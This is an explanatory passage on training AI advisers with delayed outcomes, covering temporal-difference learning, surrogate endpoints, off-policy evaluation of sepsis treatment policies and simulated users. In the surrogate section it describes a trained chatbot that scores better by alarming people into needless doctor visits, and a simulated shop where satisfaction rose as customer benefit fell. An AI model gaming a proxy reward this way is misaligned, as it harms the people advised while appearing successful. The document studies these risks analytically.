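Games and robotics also have late rewards, and the usual tool for handling them is a value function. It gives the total reward expected from a situation onwards:

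v(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the current situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With an accurate value function, a trainer can score a step immediately by checking whether it led to a better situation. In the doctor example, 96% of people who see a doctor do well, compared with 90% of those who don't. If the visit causes the difference, a booking that makes a visit certain for someone who would otherwise have stayed at home is worth 0.06, and the trainer can award that on the day the person books.

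The most common way to learn these values is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the algorithm calculates an error:

error = r + γ · v(next situation) − v(current situation)

The algorithm then adjusts the current value to make the error smaller. Over many repetitions, information about the final result reaches earlier steps, but this can be very slow. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the values grows exponentially with the number of delay steps. The algorithm can instead wait for the final result and use it directly, but that result includes the effects of everything else that happened along the way.

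Discounting reduces this noise by giving distant rewards less weight, but it can leave them with almost none. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a benefit a year away counts for about a fortieth of the same benefit today, so training would hardly favour advice to save for retirement.

Many methods also give more credit to actions that happened shortly before the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues describe an agent that picks up a key, wanders for hundreds of steps and then reaches a reward behind a locked door. The wandering gets more credit than picking up the key because it came later. Advice that led to a recovery two months later could lose credit in the same way.

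Return decomposition tries to find the steps that mattered, however early they came. In the version that Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer, a neural network predicts the final result after every step, and each step's reward is the change in the prediction. An invented conversation about a cough might look like this:

| Step | Predicted chance of a good outcome | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
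| Start | 0.90 | |
| Greeting | 0.90 | 0 |
| Advice to see a doctor | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| Person books a visit | 0.95 | +0.03 |
| Visit takes place | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| Person recovers | 1.00 | +0.04 |

The rewards and the starting prediction add up to the final result. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that spreading a reward along a sequence doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the total stays the same.

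*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simpler method that gives every step an equal share of the final reward. People may do something similar. *Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2024) compared several learning models with people who had to find a goal on a grid and got feedback only at the end. The model that gave every decision equal credit matched people's performance best. Models that used temporal-difference learning started more slowly than people but eventually did better.

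All of these methods learn from recorded sequences of situations, actions and rewards, and the network in *RUDDER* trains only on completed sequences. A game can produce thousands of these, but records of advice usually end with the conversation, so they would lack the last three rows of the table.

Even with full records, a predicted outcome can change because of what the adviser finds out. If a chatbot asks whether someone smokes and the answer is yes, the predicted outcome gets worse and the question receives a negative reward. The effects of good and bad answers balance out over many conversations, but with few records, training could discourage useful questions.

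### When can an early measurement replace a late result?

Rewarding a booked appointment means using it as a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that takes the place of a later result. Doctors use tumour size in this way as a surrogate for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build on a condition for valid surrogates that the statistician Ross Prentice published in 1989:

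W ⊥ Y | S, X

W is whether the person got the advice, Y is the late result, S is the surrogate, and X is what we know about the person beforehand. ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". So among people with the same background and surrogate value, those who got the advice must do no better or worse in the end than those who didn't.

A doctor's appointment can fail this test if the advice also affects health in other ways, for example by worrying people. It can also fail because of confounding. In the version of the example where visits do nothing but healthier people are more likely to go, a trainer would predict from the records that raising visits from 40% to 70% prevents 18 bad outcomes per 1,000 people, when it prevents none. Including people's prior health in X would correct the prediction, if the trainer has that information.

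### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index. This requires two datasets. One contains early measurements and late results, but needn't show who got the advice. The trainer uses it to fit a prediction of the late result:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The other dataset comes from a short experiment that has only the early measurements. The trainer calculates μ for everyone in it and compares the two groups' averages. The difference estimates the effect on the late result if Prentice's condition holds and the same early measurements predict the same late results in both datasets. Athey and colleagues call this second requirement comparability.

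Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial had offered the programme to 4,405 people and withheld it from 1,040. GAIN raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over the next nine years, or 36 quarters. The researchers set aside the late results from Riverside and tried to predict this effect from early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments. They fitted the index on 13,725 people in three other counties, without using data on who had been in the programme there.

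| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

If we assume after six quarters that the effect so far will continue, we get almost twice the true figure, because the programme's benefits faded. The index accounts for the many people who find work early but don't keep it. It also came close for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

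Because they had the late results, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions. With one quarter of data, Prentice's condition clearly failed. With six quarters, they found no sign that the programme had effects the early records missed. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records. This may have done little harm, because a difference that affects the programme and control groups equally cancels out when their averages are subtracted.

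The accuracy depends heavily on these assumptions. Without Prentice's condition, six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The test also favoured the index, which used early employment to predict average employment over a period that included those same quarters. Nobody could have known in 1990 that six quarters would be enough while three would not. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past experiments. Such a library could be very useful for common kinds of advice.

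### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that more than 250,000 US patients a year received them for this purpose.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs to find out who responded (*Preliminary report*, 1989). A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients were randomly assigned an active drug or a placebo. The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743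 on placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Everyone in this comparison had responded well as measured by the surrogate. A reward for suppressing extra beats would have favoured the treatment that killed more people. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls it a "surrogate paradox" when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better results but makes the results themselves worse. Fleming and Powers think the drugs probably had other, harmful effects that the heartbeat measurements didn't capture.

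A surrogate, an early measure used in place of a later outcome, can mislead even when the two are strongly correlated. Fleming and Powers describe a trial in 1,233 patients with kidney failure, where those with more red blood cells were less likely to die at either dose of the drug Epogen. Yet the higher dose, which raised red cell levels, increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%. A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. In another trial, interferon reduced serious infections by 70% in people with a rare immune disease, but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures that researchers had considered using as surrogates.

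### Why training on a surrogate is riskier than measuring with one

A surrogate that works well for evaluating a finished adviser can fail as a training reward. Training favours any change that raises the surrogate, including changes that do nothing for the late result. Suppose one version of a chatbot explains clearly when a cough needs a doctor, while another hints that any cough could be cancer. The alarming version also brings in 200 people per 1,000 with minor colds, who gain nothing from the visit, and its warnings cause some harm through worry:

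| Per 1,000 people advised | Clear version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who see a doctor | 300 | 500 |
| Bad outcomes prevented, as predicted from visits | 18 | 30 |
| Bad outcomes actually prevented by visits | 18 | 18 |
| Bad outcomes caused by worry | 0 | 6 |
| Net benefit | 18 | 12 |

The prediction is exactly right for the clear version, but training would favor the alarming one. Ratings at the end of a conversation carry the same risk. In the simulated shop, satisfaction rose while customers benefited less.

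Errors in a surrogate score that average out to zero across versions become misleading when a trainer picks the version with the highest score. If half of the variation in scores among 100 versions reflects real benefit and the other half is unrelated to it, about half of the top version's apparent advantage over the average will be illusory.

Using several surrogates helps. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets people to click on an advertisement without making them want the product. Also measuring how long they stay on the website exposes some of this. But training can also teach a model to keep people on a website longer, so the trainer still needs to check late results. One way is to keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version and see later whether the new one did better.

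In medicine, such checks can take a lot of evidence. According to Fleming and Powers, researchers used trials with 500,000 patients in total to establish that lower blood pressure is a good surrogate for fewer strokes. They had to examine each class of drugs separately because each could have its own side effects. Even then, blood pressure predicted heart failure poorly. Cholesterol levels had worked as a surrogate for judging statins, but torcetrapib, a later drug from another class, improved cholesterol levels and increased deaths. A retrained chatbot may likewise raise the surrogate in a new way, and then the old evidence no longer applies.

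### Recommendations and conversations

Companies that recommend products or videos face the same delays. Athey and colleagues quote a 2019 report in which practitioners who run online experiments say that most take two weeks or less, although the companies want to know the long-term effect.

A result that hasn't arrived yet can look like a failure. Suppose 10% of people who see product A buy it, all within a day, while 15% of people who see product B buy it, but only a third of those buyers do so in the first week. After a week, A has sold to 10% and B to 5%. A system that counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a lost sale will recommend the worse product. A system that accounts for B's delay can divide 5% by one-third and get the correct 15%. This works when every sale eventually appears in the records. But most people who get advice from a chatbot may never report how it turned out, and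 waiting longer won't supply those results.

People also use a recommender or chatbot repeatedly, whereas a job-training programme ends. Earlier surrogate methods estimate the long-term effects of short-term treatments, and *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) extends them to treatments that continue. With an adviser, two weeks of use may show the benefit of good answers before any loss of the user's own skill appears.

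One approach for language models is to learn a value function, which in experiments on the mental-health chatbot Ash predicts whether users will return. Simulating future outcomes also avoids the wait, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation.

Another approach is to split a single late result among the steps that led to it. *Seeking Disagreement*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Gao, Meng and Blanchet, fits a score for each step so that the scores add up to the observed result. The method combines a flexible model, which needs a lot of data, with simpler models based on knowledge of the task, and explores where the models disagree. In a small advertising simulation, it learned much better than a standard method that waited for the delayed reward. The other tests used simulated sepsis patients and a maze, so the project doesn't show how well the method would work on conversations.

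Each reply in a conversation would get a score, and the scores would add up to a measure of how the person fared months later. But confounding can distort these scores too. Replies that urge someone to go to hospital mostly appear in conversations with very ill people, so they will get low scores even if they save lives, unless the model accounts for the illness.

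## Can records of past decisions show whether new advice would do better?

Hospitals, lenders and helplines keep records of past decisions and how they turned out. If a trainer could use these records to work out how a new adviser would have done, nobody would have to wait for new results or be the first to try untested advice. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, because the records come from one policy and the trainer wants to know the value of another. But a record shows only the result of what somebody did, and the new policy would often have done something else.

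### Reweighting old records

Suppose a helpline tells people with a cough either to see a doctor or to wait. It chooses at random, with an 80% chance of recommending a doctor if the cough has lasted for weeks and a 20% chance if it is recent. A trainer wants to know what would happen if the helpline told everyone to see a doctor.

Importance weighting estimates this by counting some records more than others:

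estimated value = (1/n) Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · r

Here n is the number of records, and Σ means adding them up. In each record, x is what the helpline knew about the caller, a is the advice it gave, and r is the result, with 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one. μ(a|x) is the probability that the old policy gives this advice to such a caller, and π(a|x) is the same probability under the new policy. With 200 invented records:

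| Cough | Advice given | Callers | Good results | μ | π | Weight | Weighted good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | See a doctor | 20 | 19 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 95 |
| Recent | Wait | 80 | 76 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting | See a doctor | 80 | 64 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 80 |
| Lasting | Wait | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The helpline recommended a doctor to only one in five callers with a recent cough, so each record of that recommendation counts as five callers. The weighted good results add up to 175, so the new policy's estimated success rate is 175/200, or 87.5%, compared with 84.5% for the old policy. Most of the 100 callers told to see a doctor had the more serious coughs, so a trainer who counted only their 83 good results, without weighting them, would have concluded that the new policy was worse.

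The estimate is right on average if two conditions hold. The old policy must sometimes have done whatever the new one would do, a condition statisticians call overlap. And x must include everything that influenced both the choice and the result, or confounding remains. The helpline meets both conditions because it chose at random with known probabilities.

### Combining weights with predictions

A trainer could instead fit a model that predicts the result of each kind of advice for each kind of caller, then average its predictions for what the new policy would do. This avoids large weights, but any error in the predictions goes straight into the estimate. The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods:

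estimated value = (1/n) Σ { q(x, π) + [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · [r − q(x, a)] }

q(x, π) is the predicted result of the new policy's advice, and q(x, a) is the predicted result of the advice the caller actually got. The second part uses the prediction errors in the records to correct the first.

Suppose the model predicts a 90% success rate for everyone told to see a doctor, so its predictions alone give an estimate of 90%. Of the 20 callers with a recent cough who got this advice, 19 had good results, one more than predicted. With a weight of 5, this adds 5. Of the 80 callers with a lasting cough who got it, 64 had good results, eight fewer than predicted. With a weight of 1.25, this subtracts 10. The net correction is −5 over 200 callers, or −2.5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 87.5%.

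If the predictions are right but the trainer wrongly believes that the helpline recommended a doctor to half of each group, the estimate is again 87.5%. The prediction errors add up to zero in each group, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate. If the predictions and the assumed recommendation rates are both wrong, nothing corrects the error, and the estimate is 83%.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) found that the combined method gave less variable estimates than existing methods. An earlier paper, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), argues that one can usually model the past policy quite well. That is plausible when a website's own software chose which advertisements to show, but less plausible when a doctor made the decisions.

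### Why long records hardly count

Hospital treatment involves a series of decisions, and so does a long conversation. The weight of a whole record is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose a new policy always takes one fixed action in each situation, and the logged action matches it half the time. The chance that a ten-step record matches at every step is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A record with any mismatch gets a weight of zero. Out of 10,000 records, about ten have a nonzero weight, which is 1,024 for each.

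A common remedy, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps a few huge weights from producing absurd results, but it can bias the estimate towards short records. Suppose 500 patients stay in hospital for two steps, and 500 sicker ones stay for ten. About 125 of the short stays match the new advice, but there is a 61% chance that none of the long ones do, in which case the estimate describes only the healthier patients.

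Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, encountered this problem with MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from Boston. They trained a policy for giving sepsis patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even for a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

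One of the estimates ranked never treating anyone as the best policy, because it scored that policy using only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. Predictions from a model built from the same records were no better. They put the learned policy's score at about 70, but Gottesman and colleagues calculated that even saving every patient would score only about 50, unless their stays also became much shorter.

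### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of the same two treatments. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other US hospitals (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018).

They divided a maximum of 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and assigned the patient at each step to one of 750 states, based on 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The two treatments had five dose levels each, giving 25 possible actions. The algorithm used how often each action led from one state to another to calculate the policy with the best expected survival. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. The researchers built 500 such models, each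 with a different grouping of patients into states, and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit.

The AI Clinician's estimated value in the test hospitals was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors, using weighted importance sampling. Taken literally, that gain would mean preventing well over half of the deaths. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations.

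That last finding is weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already found the same pattern for their own policy, with the fewest deaths where actual and recommended doses agreed. But they found much the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose goes with a higher death rate almost regardless of what the policy recommends.

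Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, also criticized the value estimate. In most of the 500 models, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the method lets hard cases drop out of the AI's score, because when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly at all against an AI that would have treated the patient differently.

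They also objected to the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the record may show a normal blood pressure and a drug that seems unnecessary. They partly reproduced the system with 5,366 patients, and their version recommended no treatment for one patient during hours when the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

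In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the reproduction used a different model and a fraction of the patients. They agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They added that the AI Clinician was far from ready for use on patients.

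The reply is convincing about the reproduction but less so about the score. If the method can rank no treatment above treatment, it may overrate other policies too. Komorowski and colleagues point out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That may be enough to judge a single decision, but three actions in a row, each with a 5% chance, would occur in only one record out of 8,000. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) later identified groups of patients whose records contained no example of the dose the AI Clinician suggested.

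Follow-up work has concentrated on safety and on how doctors react to AI recommendations. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) checked the AI Clinician against four clinical hazards. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with 24 patient scenarios. Neither kind of study can show whether more patients survive. According to a review, *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

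### A narrower question about vasopressin

In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors usually give norepinephrine first to raise it, but it is unclear when they should add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a rule for this decision on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. Doctors at those hospitals had given vasopressin to 31% of the patients. Under the rule, 87% would have received it.

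The rule again had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions under weighted importance sampling. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The link with deaths depended on how the researchers analysed the data. When they discounted later rewards more steeply, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, and the interval included no effect. The result was also no longer significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials didn't test this rule, so they don't refute it. Kalimouttou and colleagues had not tried the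 rule on patients either, and they say it needs randomised trials before bedside use.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

The vasopressin records did not include the source of each patient's infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. Both could affect treatment and survival. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong the effect of such an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

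Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. When an outcome is common, as death is in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of the risks. Here that is √0.81, or 0.9. The formula takes the inverse, RR = 1/0.9, or about 1.11:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

An unrecorded difference between patients could explain the whole association if, after accounting for the recorded differences, it was linked to both death and matching the rule by a factor of 1.46 each. Links of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. An infection that surgeons can't reach may well raise the risk of death by that much, but it is unknown whether it is linked as strongly to matching the rule.

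Other methods give a range for a policy's value. They start with a number, Γ (gamma), that limits how far hidden factors may multiply or divide the odds that someone got the advice. Suppose 500 of 1,000 similar people got some advice, and 100 of the 500 did badly. If there are no hidden factors, the advice would also have turned out badly for 100 of the other 500, so its success rate would be 80%.

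With Γ = 2, each of those 100 people stands for between half a person and two people in the other group. The advice would then have turned out badly for 50 to 200 of the others, so its success rate is between 70% and 85%. If 75% of the people without the advice did well, the same calculation gives 62.5% to 81% for going without it. The ranges overlap, so the records no longer show that the advice helps.

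When hidden factors can affect every decision in a long series, the range of estimates for a new policy may become too wide to be useful. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) narrows the range by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision. In a sepsis simulation, this method could distinguish a policy with antibiotics from one without them for values of Γ, the assumed limit on the hidden factors' influence, up to 5.6, while a simpler bound failed above 1.75. Records can't show the true Γ, so someone who knows how the decisions were made has to judge which values are plausible.

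### What medical and business records leave out

MIMIC-III covers more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions from 2001 to 2012. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, extends to 2019, and a similar public database, eICU, draws on 208 US hospitals. These databases record vital signs, laboratory results, drug doses and deaths in great detail. But according to Kalimouttou and colleagues, MIMIC-IV and eICU cover only the time in intensive care. Their study had no data on survivors' later mental or physical abilities, so a policy that saved lives but left more people disabled would have looked entirely successful.

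Even the drug records need a lot of interpretation. In the AI Clinician's test database, Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. Many hospitals hadn't recorded how fast the drugs were given, so the researchers had to exclude those hospitals.

Loan records have a more basic gap, the same selective labels problem as the bail records. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them default. A new policy would approve the same 600 plus 100 more, all from a group the lender has always refused. The default rate among the 700 could be anywhere from 4.3%, if none of the extra 100 default, to 18.6%, if all of them do.

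Importance weighting can't narrow this range, because these applicants had zero probability of approval under the lender's old policy. If the lender had approved a random tenth of them, each of those loans could be counted as ten. Even then, the records would show only what is good for the lender. Someone deciding whether to borrow also needs to know how earlier borrowers fared, including those who repaid on time but had to go without other things to do so.

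### Records of actions are not records of advice

Medical records show the dose a patient got, but rarely what a colleague or a computer suggested. When researchers use these records to score an adviser, they usually assume that doctors would follow its advice exactly.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds 100 similar past cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. The system scored higher than the doctors overall when evaluated with weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. It scored significantly worse in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems, and had no detectable advantage over the doctors in those cases.

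The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 US critical-care physicians. Some saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw options to avoid. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment, and the table shows how often the choice was one of the top-rated ones:

| Advice | If physicians had always followed it | What physicians actually chose |
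|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Physicians made significantly better decisions when given a single recommendation than when given options to avoid. A trainer who assumed that physicians follow all advice would have chosen to give them the options to avoid. When a recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a better treatment close to it, and a few said the advice had made them think harder about the case.

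Without advice, physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, and none of the three formats differed significantly from that, so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helped. But the simplest adherence model, with a single θ for all advice, predicts a score between 31.8% and 47.1% for the single recommendation, so it can't produce 56.3%.

### Unknown probabilities and unrepeatable text

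People don't record how likely they were to choose otherwise, so a trainer has to estimate μ from what others did in similar cases. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) tried ten settings of a model that predicts clinicians' choices. The best had a Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities where 0 is perfect, of 0.487 for diabetes and 0.755 for sepsis. Small errors in μ multiply over a series of decisions. If the true probability is 50% at each step and the estimate is 40%, the weight is 25% too large after one step and more than nine times its correct value after ten.

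A doctor's choice may look random only because the record lacks what the doctor saw at the bedside. If what the doctor saw also affects the patient's survival, the variation the model treats as chance is hidden confounding.

When the old adviser is a chatbot, its developer can calculate μ exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. But long replies almost never repeat word for word. If a new model assigns each token of a 200-token reply a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the reply's weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. If each probability is 5% higher, the weight is about 17,000, so a handful of conversations with large weights would determine the estimate.

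*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making a language model choose among 25 combinations of doses instead of writing freely. The model proposes eight candidates, possibly with repeats, and a second model trained on past outcomes picks one. A separate language model writes an explanation afterwards, so persuasive wording can't affect the choice. On 500 test patients from MIMIC-III, the doubly robust estimate was 0.88 for this system and 0.67 for the doctors, on a scale where true values lie between −1 and 1.

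Reducing text to 25 choices made the evaluation possible, but the estimates were imprecise. The effective sample size was 1.9, meaning the weighted data were about as informative as 1.9 equally weighted patients. One patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The same method gave a policy of random doses a value of −1.5, which is impossible. At a second hospital, the system's advantage over the doctors was 0.06, and chance could explain it. Pei and colleagues say these estimates don't establish an effect on deaths.

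A chatbot's developer could sort replies similarly, for example into "see a doctor today", "see a doctor this week" and "wait". But two replies in the same category can differ in how many people they persuade or frighten, and the developer still wouldn't know what happened to most people. The developer could choose the category at random for a small share of users and follow them up, but that would be a new randomised trial rather than a study of old records.

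## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

A simulation can show how the same person responds to different advice, whereas an old record shows only what happened after the advice that was given. A trainer can have a language model play a patient, give it some advice, then return to the same point in the conversation and try something else. Comparing the two outcomes lets the trainer estimate the value of the advice within minutes and without risk to anyone. But the comparison is useful only if simulated people resemble real ones in what they say to the adviser, what they do afterwards and what happens to them as a result.

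### How to build a simulated user

A simulated user is usually an ordinary language model instructed to play a person. The instructions describe a persona, such as an impatient customer, and a goal. They also contain facts that the adviser doesn't have and a rule for ending the conversation.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the full instructions for a simulated user who wants help writing a document. The model playing the user gets a finished article that represents what the user has in mind, and is told not to copy from it. It should begin with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. Before each message, it notes what the assistant's draft still lacks. When it is satisfied, or decides that the assistant can't help, it sends a fixed signal that ends the conversation. The article has to stay hidden from the assistant, because otherwise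 the assistant wouldn't need to find out what the user wants.

Developers score an assistant by how many simulated users it helps, and they can train one by using those scores as a reward. Training is the riskier use of simulated users, as it is with surrogate outcomes, so it needs a more realistic simulator.

### Rewarding a reply for what comes next

Wu and colleagues wanted an assistant that asks useful questions. Rewarding each reply by itself discourages this, since a question doesn't solve anything until the user has answered it. Their method, CollabLLM, scores a reply by what it leads to:

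1. The assistant writes a possible reply to the user's latest message.
2. A simulated user responds, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. The trainer repeats this three times from the same reply.
3. The trainer scores each of the three conversations as a whole.
4. The reply gets the average of the three scores as its reward.

The trainer does the same for other possible replies and favours those with the highest averages. The score for a conversation is:

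R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

Task success is scored by comparing the result with a reference, for example by running tests on a program. A second term penalises long conversations. In the programming tasks, λ (lambda) is 0.0005 per token, so 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.5, and the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. Another language model acts as the judge and rates how engaging the assistant was from 0 to 1.

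In one example, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied a program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. Another reply asked what the user needed. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first reply. Testing the code gave both replies zero, because the first reply's program was wrong and the second reply contained no program. When the trainer simulated two more turns, the question scored much higher, because the simulated user's answer led to a correct program.

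This is credit assignment by replaying the conversation. Three continuations give only a rough average, but the trainer can pay for more.

Wu and colleagues used simulated users to train a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. So training on simulated users can help real ones. But a document is finished when the conversation ends, so its author can judge it then, whereas someone who asks about a five-week cough still has to decide whether to see a doctor.

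### Do simulated users talk like real ones?

Simulated users tend to write too much and be too polite. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Even when the model was told to be brief or shown real messages, a classifier could still tell its conversations from real ones.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, with the same AI agent serving them all. Among people, 29% of messages were short and 15.3% were polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% were short and 49% were polite. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at the start, and they used less accusatory language than people did.

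This made the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. To compare how often people and a simulator did something, they divided twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two. For politeness, that gives 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49), or 48 out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small test, the researchers wrote a persona based on their findings, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because the persona made some behaviour more realistic and other behaviour less so.

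Simulated customers also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and 18% for its overall quality, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check of the company's database. Some of them may not have noticed a mistake in their booking, so their verdicts aren't necessarily right.

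### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to play a person. Another was trained on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to write the user's next message.

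The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages to the untrained one 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57% of the time.

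This problem didn't show up in the scores during training. The role-play version had improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with its own simulated user. When Suh and colleagues paired it with the simulator based on real messages, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained on that simulator scored 82.5. Testing an assistant on a simulator it wasn't trained with is therefore an easy way to catch some of these failures. Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but training a larger model on real messages to simulate the user did.

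CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and it did help real people. But the two studies trained different models with different rewards, and CollabLLM's reward directly favoured short, engaging conversations. Some of the gain may have come from that reward rather than from how realistic the simulated user was.

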